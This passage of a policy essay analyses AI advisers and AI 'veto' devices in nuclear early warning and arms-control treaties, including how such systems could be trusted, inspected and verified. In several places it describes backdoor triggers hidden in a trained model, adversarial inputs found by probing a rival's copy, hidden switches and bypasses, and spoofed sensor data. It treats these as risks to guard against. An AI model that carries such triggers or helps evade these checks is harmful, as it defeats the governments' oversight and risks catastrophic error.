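Even a small suspicion does harm. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI always answers "false", and a 90% chance that it is an honest check. The chance of hearing "false" is then:

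in a real attack: (0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.109

in a false alarm: (0.9 × 0.99) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.991

After the answer, the chance of a real attack is 0.109 ÷ (0.109 + 0.991), or about 10%. The leader's mild doubt about the machine makes that chance ten times as large as it would be with a check he fully trusted.

Leaders could still doubt an AI with a good record, because every known warning of a nuclear missile attack has been false, and an AI that always answered "false" would have been right every time. They would need to know that it would answer "real" during an actual attack. Governments could test it on real test launches and on simulated attacks mixed into its ordinary data, provided that it couldn't tell the simulations from the rest of the data.

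A better solution is to train the AI only to be right about whether missiles are coming, with no reward for what the leader does next. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) assumes that mediators do not value honesty for its own sake, but an AI trained this way would have no reason to bias its answer towards peace. The leader would still have to believe that the engineers had trained it this way and that the training had worked.

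Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that unbiased mediators can be credible when lying would hurt them. Democratic governments, for example, have more to lose by lying because their press is more likely to expose it. Exposure wouldn't embarrass a program, so its builders would have to bear the consequences. The two governments could agree to open the AI's complete records after every alarm, although this would do little good if the alarm had been real.

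Kydd's remedy is a mediator on the listener's side, which suggests giving each government its own AI adviser rather than a shared one. A leader would be more likely to believe an adviser built by his own people, who want to protect the country as well as keep the peace. A single AI can't favour both sides at once, but two governments could share sensor data and each run its own adviser on it. National advisers would do less to build trust between the governments. Kydd finds that a mediator can build such trust only if it cares about the issue in dispute and holds a moderate position on it. Mediators biased towards one side fail, as do those that want only cooperation.

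A joint veto would act without a leader's agreement, so it would not have to persuade him during an alarm. But he would have the same doubts earlier, when deciding whether to install it.

### Building and running a shared machine

Neither government is likely to accept a model trained by companies in the other country. Whoever trains it could teach it to answer "false" whenever a secret pattern appears in the data, and nobody has a reliable way to find such a trigger. No neutral trainer is available either. Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed out that private companies do most AI research and no international body governs it. An international agency could hire its own engineers, but it would depend on the two rivals for nearly all its knowledge of missiles and sensors.

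Each country could instead train its own model on the same shared data, and the machine could show both answers to both governments. If the models agreed that an alarm was false, neither leader would have to rely on the other side's engineers. If they disagreed, each leader would probably believe his own country's model. Checking whether two sets of sensors report the same launch is a simple task that might not need a trained model, only a short program that both governments could read in full.

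The machine would work best with raw data, which states least want to share. Steinbruner notes that the United States could protect its secrets only by withholding its sensor output and processing methods. Some Russians suggested starting with full data on one region of common concern, such as Iran. But American sensors work in much the same way everywhere, so detailed data about Iranian missiles would also reveal how well the United States could detect Russian ones.

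A sealed machine might ease this conflict by taking in both sides' raw data and releasing only a short answer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly suggests that AI could reshape the old tension between security and transparency when inspecting AI projects. But even short answers would leak some information. A country could launch small rockets from different places and learn from the machine's answers which ones its rival's sensors had missed. Greater secrecy would also make the answers harder for either government to check.

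The AI's location matters because the host controls the building, the electricity and the cables. In 2000 the Americans hosted the centre that opened, and the one planned for Moscow stalled over Russian tax rules. Putting the AI in a neutral country would remove the advantage of hosting, but the data would have to travel over longer links that either side could cut. Running identical copies in the two capitals seems safer. Both would receive the same data, so a difference between their answers would show that something had gone wrong, though not who was responsible.

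The obvious rule is that both governments must approve every update, but this would slow repairs. After the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD could change its faulty test message without asking Moscow. With a joint system, it would have needed Moscow's consent, and Moscow might have delayed or asked for something in return. The governments could let either side disconnect its own copy while waiting for a repair, as long as neither could alter the software alone.

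Suspicion of tampering would be hardest to handle in a crisis. Both sides could compare digital fingerprints of the software, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the file. Matching fingerprints would show that the copies were still identical, but not that the original was clean or the input data genuine. Inspectors would have to check the hardware separately.

A government that remained suspicious would disconnect its copy. The other side might take this as a sign of an approaching attack, and it could be right, because a state planning a first strike would have good reason to claim that the machine was corrupt and stop sending data. The two governments could agree in advance that either must announce a disconnection and give its evidence. That would make a false claim more awkward but wouldn't prevent one.

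If the machine only gives advice, both governments can live with losing it, as long as neither has let its own warning system decay.

With a joint veto, the same suspicion could be disastrous. A country's rival would help build, update and maintain a device that could stop the country from retaliating. The rival could disarm the country by sabotaging a fail-closed device, and a government that wanted to strike first could break its own copy of a fail-open one. Each side could protect itself by keeping some weapons outside the veto, such as those on submarines, but it would then worry about how many the other had kept.

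## Writing an AI veto into an arms control treaty

Instead of sharing a machine, two rivals could also each install an AI veto in their own command systems, under a treaty that lets each side's inspectors check that the other's veto is in place and works. No government appears to have proposed this publicly. Governments have made short promises about human control of nuclear weapons. They had machines that launch weapons in mind, but installing a machine that can block a launch would also break some of those promises.

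### What existing promises allow

In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human involved in actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, as quoted in Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. An AI adviser is compatible with this promise if people assess its advice. A soft veto is also compatible, since the machine only holds the order and a person decides whether to release it. It is doubtful that a hard veto is compatible, because holding or releasing an order is a step in executing the president's decision, and no human takes part in that step.

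The word "terminate" in the promise also limits how a veto could work. A device that blocked every message to the forces would also block orders to stop, such as a recall of bombers heading to their targets, so a veto would have to let those orders through. A machine that blocked all further strikes after a first exchange would in effect end a nuclear war without any human deciding to end it. That isn't what the promise describes, though many people would welcome the result.

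The United States repeated the promise in its 2026 report to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the new version, which no longer mentions "all actions critical to" the decision. Read literally, the new version might require only one human somewhere in the process.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account adds "instead of AI". On a narrow reading, the agreement allows even a hard veto, because blocking a launch isn't a decision to use nuclear weapons. But a president who can't launch without an AI system's authorization shares control of the decision with it, and the Chinese wording seems to rule this out.

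The clearest obstacle to a hard veto is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23), which passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the UN, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. A device that no human can override is not under human control, even if it can only block a launch. Another paragraph urged nuclear states to declare that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. That paragraph alone would allow a hard veto, because a veto does not initiate nuclear use.

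The resolution is not legally binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained (RSIS, 2026).

American legislation is more permissive. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2023, would deny federal money for using an autonomous system to launch a nuclear weapon or choose its target without meaningful human control. A veto does neither, so the bill would allow even a hard veto. Congress didn't pass it, but the defence authorisation law for 2025 includes the milder policy statement about "positive human actions". A literal reading of that statement also allows a hard veto.

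| Commitment | Advice | Soft veto | Hard veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| American promise, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| British promise, 2022 | Yes | Only if officials can release the order at once | No |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Block Nuclear Launch bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US defence law for 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, read literally |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Yes | Yes | No |
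| Russian report, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

The British promise is stricter about delay than the others because it requires human political control "at all times". If a machine held an order for twelve hours and nobody could release it sooner, the prime minister would lose control for that time. Russia told the 2026 conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, but a hard veto would override that judgement whenever the machine blocked an order.

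A soft veto fulfills these promises only while the people who can override it are alive and reachable. If an attack kills them, the soft veto becomes a hard veto unless the designers have provided for that case.

All these readings are open to dispute because the promises are vague. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds that states haven't defined which actions must stay under human oversight. One government may take "human control" to mean that a person has to act, while another may take it to mean that a person only has to supervise. Lin also finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early-warning data. A treaty that required a veto would have to settle these questions, at least for the veto device.

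### Negotiations after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump made no attempt to negotiate a successor. He also turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's central limits while the two countries worked on a new agreement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that included China.

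China has little reason to accept limits. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), China and the United States last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States broke off strategic stability talks with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

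On 19 November 2026 the three presidents met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Their statement, which the Chinese government published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. In the last, they reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration doesn't mention AI, and the Arms Control Association notes that it contains no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing the risks.

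Daryl Kimball, who directs the Association, calls the dialogue useful but "woefully insufficient". The same three countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in a separate meeting. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave CNBC two descriptions of the outcome. The first was that humans should always take part in any military decisions that AI makes, and the second was that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. A hard veto breaks the first rule, because the machine blocks a launch on its own, but it complies with the second. China's account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that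 Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

One advantage of a treaty requiring a veto in these talks is that it wouldn't limit the number of weapons, so China wouldn't have to accept a permanently smaller arsenal or wait for the other two to reduce theirs. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi's statement at the summit left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, though one omission is weak evidence of a new policy. But a country with 600 warheads has more to lose than one with 5,000 if a faulty veto keeps part of its force from launching.

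### The closest published proposal

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes that nuclear states add automated "firebreaks" to their command systems, ideally under a binding agreement. A firebreak would stop any action leading to nuclear use unless a human had approved it. Kimball suggests that governments begin with technical talks on how to build the firebreaks.

A treaty could require both a firebreak, which prevents a machine from acting without a person's approval, and an AI veto, which prevents a person from acting without the machine's approval. But in one of his examples, Kimball wants AI that assists early warning to remain physically disconnected from launch authority, which would rule out some vetoes. A veto that checks whether a warning is sound needs some connection between the two, even if that connection can hold back an order but not send one.

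Kimball also proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, that independent auditors check their practices, and that a standing group of government experts discuss the dangers. These steps could come before any treaty on a veto and would give governments practice in describing their command systems to one another, something they have so far avoided.

### The clauses of a veto treaty

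Missiles in silos are the easiest weapons to cover, because they stay in one place and satellites can count them. The United States has up to 400 of them, and Kimball puts its total at fewer than 800 strategic launchers. A treaty limited to silos would cover roughly half of those launchers and leave out the submarines.

Negotiators would have to specify where the veto device is physically installed, because China and the United States define nuclear command and control differently. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese term refers mainly to software and applications, while the American one includes the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, deciding and directing the forces. If the treaty required a veto "in the nuclear command system", the two governments could interpret it differently. Wording such as "in the launch equipment of every silo" would leave less room for disagreement.

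The lock in the silo could be simple, with the AI in a command centre. The missile would need both the usual launch order and a release signal from the AI.

To prevent war by false alarm, the machine could hold a launch order until two independent kinds of sensor had reported an attack. To reassure a rival who fears a first strike, it would have to hold the order until instruments had confirmed a nuclear explosion on its own country's territory. The second rule would enforce a promise never to use these missiles first and never to launch them on warning. China already promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but the United States does not, so it is unlikely to accept a machine that enforces such a promise.

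A short program could apply either rule. AI would be more useful for judging whether the reports are genuine or whether a strike is lawful, but the more judgement a question requires, the harder it is to define a correct answer in a treaty.

A soft veto, which officials can override, protects a country from its own mistakes. It reassures a rival less, because the rival can't know whether those officials would release a first strike as soon as the president asked. The treaty could impose a minimum delay, perhaps twelve hours, on any launch that fails the AI's test. It could also require the device to notify the other government of an override. That would reassure the rival, but no military would want it because it would warn the enemy of an attack.

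The treaty would need to specify whether a veto device that breaks down allows launches (fails open) or blocks them (fails closed). Each government would want the devices in its own silos to fail open and those in its rival's to fail closed. A compromise would be a device that fails closed in peacetime but fails open once separate instruments confirm nuclear explosions. For ordinary breakdowns, the owner could report the fault through the existing nuclear risk reduction centres and replace the device within a set number of days. The treaty would also need to limit how many devices may be out of service at once, because a country could otherwise prepare an attack by declaring half of its devices broken.

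Both governments would keep a list of approved versions of the veto software and test each new version on the same secret set of cases. If a serious fault appeared, the owner could return to the last approved version without asking permission. Small changes in wording can greatly alter how a language model behaves in a simulated crisis, so approval would have to cover the model's instructions as well as the model.

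**Breach.** A missing device or an undeclared launch path would clearly violate the treaty. A device that failed an inspection might be broken or sabotaged, and a joint commission would need time to find out which. Meanwhile, the other government would want to switch off its own devices. If the treaty let it do so immediately, a single disputed fault could remove both vetoes within a day, perhaps during a crisis.

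**Withdrawal.** New START let either party leave after three months' notice. A veto treaty could copy this, but a government that was planning an attack wouldn't wait three months. The time needed to remove the devices physically gives better protection. Suppose that a crew takes six hours to remove one device, and that a country has 20 trained crews and 400 silos. The whole job would take:

400 × 6 ÷ 20 = 120 hours, or five days

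Satellites might notice crews spending five days opening silos to disable the veto devices. If the owner could instead switch the devices off from headquarters, the same missiles would be free of the veto in seconds, and nobody outside would see anything.

### Checking that the device is installed

American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases under New START, which allowed 18 inspections a year. With a similar allowance under an AI veto treaty, inspectors would catch some violations much more reliably than others.

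Suppose that a country has 400 silos and has secretly disabled the device in 40 of them. Inspectors visit 18 silos at random and always recognise a disabled device. The chance that they find at least one is:

1 − (360/400 × 359/399 × … × 343/383) = about 86%

If the country has disabled only four devices, the chance falls to about 17%. This may be acceptable, since four missiles could not destroy a rival's nuclear forces. Forty missiles might seriously damage them, so inspectors need a good chance of detecting a violation that large in time for their government to respond.

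If inspectors recognise only half of the disabled devices they examine, the chance of discovering the larger violation falls from 86% to about 60%. If the owner has built a single bypass that works for every silo, inspectors may find nothing on random visits, because each device will look intact.

### Checking the software

Inspectors could compare the software's digital fingerprint with the one in the treaty. They would have to copy the device's memory with their own equipment, because someone who had altered the software could make the device report the old fingerprint. The host would fear that the inspectors' equipment might also record secrets or plant something.

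A rival could exploit a veto device even if it runs an exact copy of the agreed model. Once both governments have the model, each can try millions of inputs in its own laboratory until it finds a pattern that makes the other side's device block a launch. In wartime, it could recreate that pattern by jamming a radar or moving its forces. Keeping the model secret would make this harder but would prevent the rival from checking what the model does.

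This conflict is smaller for a short program with a fixed rule. If the rule requires two independent sensors to agree, everyone can see that an enemy might try to blind one of them, and the owner can prepare for it. A rival learns little more by reading the code. But a rival that inspects a large neural network may find weaknesses that the owner doesn't know about.

Approved software can also receive false data. A president planning a first strike could order technicians to play a recording of an enemy attack into the device, doing on purpose what happened by accident at NORAD in November 1979. The device would work as designed and release the missiles. Inspectors would therefore also have to check the sensors and the lines from them. Sealed instruments that signed their data digitally would help, because a recording from elsewhere would lack the right signature. But the inspected country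 could still try to deceive the instruments, and would probably refuse to let a rival examine its best satellites.

This is another reason to base the test on nuclear explosions. Shock waves in the ground are much harder to fake than data on a cable, and instruments that detect them reveal less about a country's missile warning system.

### Protecting secrets

Warhead inspectors have faced a similar conflict between openness and secrecy. They need to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead, but a full measurement of its radiation could reveal how the warhead works. Engineers have therefore developed information barriers, which take the measurement inside a sealed box, compare it with agreed criteria and show only a simple result, such as a green or red light.

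The host fears that the box leaks data, and the inspectors fear that it will show a green light whatever is in the container. Simple equipment eases both fears. In *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements* (2019), the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype around a processor from the 1970s, which is far easier to examine than a modern chip. The two sides can also make several copies of a device and let inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart.

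A veto device could use much of this. It could take in secret warning data, apply the agreed test and give only a "hold" or "release" signal, and inspectors could choose which copies to install and which to dismantle. But an information barrier's task is easier. It measures a stationary object with both sides present, and they can repeat the measurement if the result looks wrong. A veto device would sit unattended in a rival's launch system for years and then have to work within seconds during a war.

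A large language model also differs in size. It can't run on a processor from the 1970s and needs modern chips with billions of components. Taking one chip apart would not show whether the others had been tampered with. A treaty could use either a simple device that inspectors understand or a capable AI that they mostly have to trust.

### Searching for bypasses and remote switches

A bypass is any way to launch a covered missile without the device releasing it. It could be a spare cable, a hidden radio receiver, a second set of launch electronics or a maintenance mode that disables the lock. Inspectors who examined only the Pentagon's equipment would miss other routes for launch orders.

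Every launch route ends at the missile. If the lock is installed there, inspectors only have to establish that nothing in the silo can start the engines unless the lock has opened. They don't have to map the whole command system, which no government would allow. Verification is still hard because the wiring is secret, the host country could hide a receiver in an ordinary-looking component, and technicians could install a bypass after the inspectors leave.

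Seals would show inspectors at their next visit that someone had opened the equipment. This would deter a host government that expects to be at peace when the inspectors return, but not one that intends to attack before then. A seal could send an alarm as soon as someone broke it, but the host could blame a fault, and false alarms would make that excuse believable.

The owner could hide a remote switch that turns the veto off, and a rival that helped build the device could hide one that makes it refuse every order. The two governments could each build one device and install both in every silo.

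| Rule | If the owner has hidden an "always release" switch | If the rival has hidden an "always refuse" switch |
|---|---|---|
| Both devices must release the missile | The rival's device can still hold the order | The rival can block every launch |
| Either device can release the missile | The owner can launch at will | The owner's device can still release the order |

Each rule removes one danger without reducing the other. Adding more devices and letting the majority decide wouldn't help, because either one government would build most of them or the governments would need a neutral builder. Designing the device jointly and dismantling randomly chosen units makes both kinds of switch harder to hide, but can't rule them out, particularly in complex chips. Cutting every connection the device doesn't need would probably do more, since a remote switch is useless if no signal can reach it.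 But the device would still need its sensor line, and a prearranged pattern in the sensor data could work as a secret command.

### Lin's case that limits on AI cannot be verified

Herbert Lin thinks nuclear rivals are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements on AI in nuclear weapons systems. In past arms control, he argues, a country could generally see the weapons it wanted to limit. It could use satellites to watch the construction of submarines and silos, and it could observe missile tests from outside the other country. AI development, by contrast, happens indoors and mostly for civilian purposes.

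On-site inspections wouldn't help much either, in his view. Inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running, and a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Governments would have to give up useful capabilities without knowing whether their rivals had done the same, so he advises them to rely on restraint in their own use of AI, which they can judge for themselves.

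Lin is discussing bans and limits. A banned program could run on any computer in the country, so inspectors who found nothing would have learned very little. A treaty that required a veto would put the burden of proof on the owner, who would have to show the device or be in violation. The treaty could also give inspectors access to the running code, which Lin says they would need.

This is a good reply for the device itself, since inspectors can count devices, open some of them and feed them test cases. But the treaty has to guarantee that no missile launches without the device, and a device in perfect order is no evidence that it is the only way to launch. To prove that there is no bypass or secret switch, inspectors have to search for something hidden, which is the problem Lin describes.

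The search is at least much smaller, because inspectors look for an extra path into a few hundred missiles at known locations rather than for a program anywhere in a country. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which Lin cites, gives some reason for optimism about such a task. It concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking treaties on AI could become comparable to those that nuclear arms control has handled successfully. The preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing its owner's secrets, and starting an incomplete inspection system early so that governments can close the gaps quickly once they want to.

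A veto treaty would suit Baker's approach because inspectors would know which hardware to examine. But the approach would be harder to apply because the hardware would sit in a nuclear launch system, where a leak could help an enemy disable the weapons and an inspector's mistake could disable them too.

How much proof of compliance a treaty needs depends on whether it covers submarines. Lin asks for high confidence, which is reasonable if a single hidden violation could lose a war. If submarines were outside the treaty, a country could still retaliate even if its rival had bypassed some veto devices, so it could tolerate weaker verification. But a treaty that left submarines out would also restrain less. If submarines carried the same veto, each government would need near certainty that the other had not cheated, and inspections of this kind couldn't provide it.

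Governments could test whether Lin or his critics are right without exposing real weapons. One team would build 100 mock silos with the agreed device and hide a bypass in half of them. A second team, with the access a treaty would allow, would try to find the bypasses. If it found nearly all of them, Lin's argument would be much weaker against a required device, at least for the kinds of bypass the builders had thought of. If it found half, the earlier figure of 60% would be about right.

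The team's false accusations would matter as much as its successes. If inspectors wrongly reported a bypass in 2% of clean silos, a fully compliant country that received 18 visits in a year would have about a 30% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁸) of being accused at least once. It could disprove the accusation only by letting the rival's inspectors look more closely at the missile.
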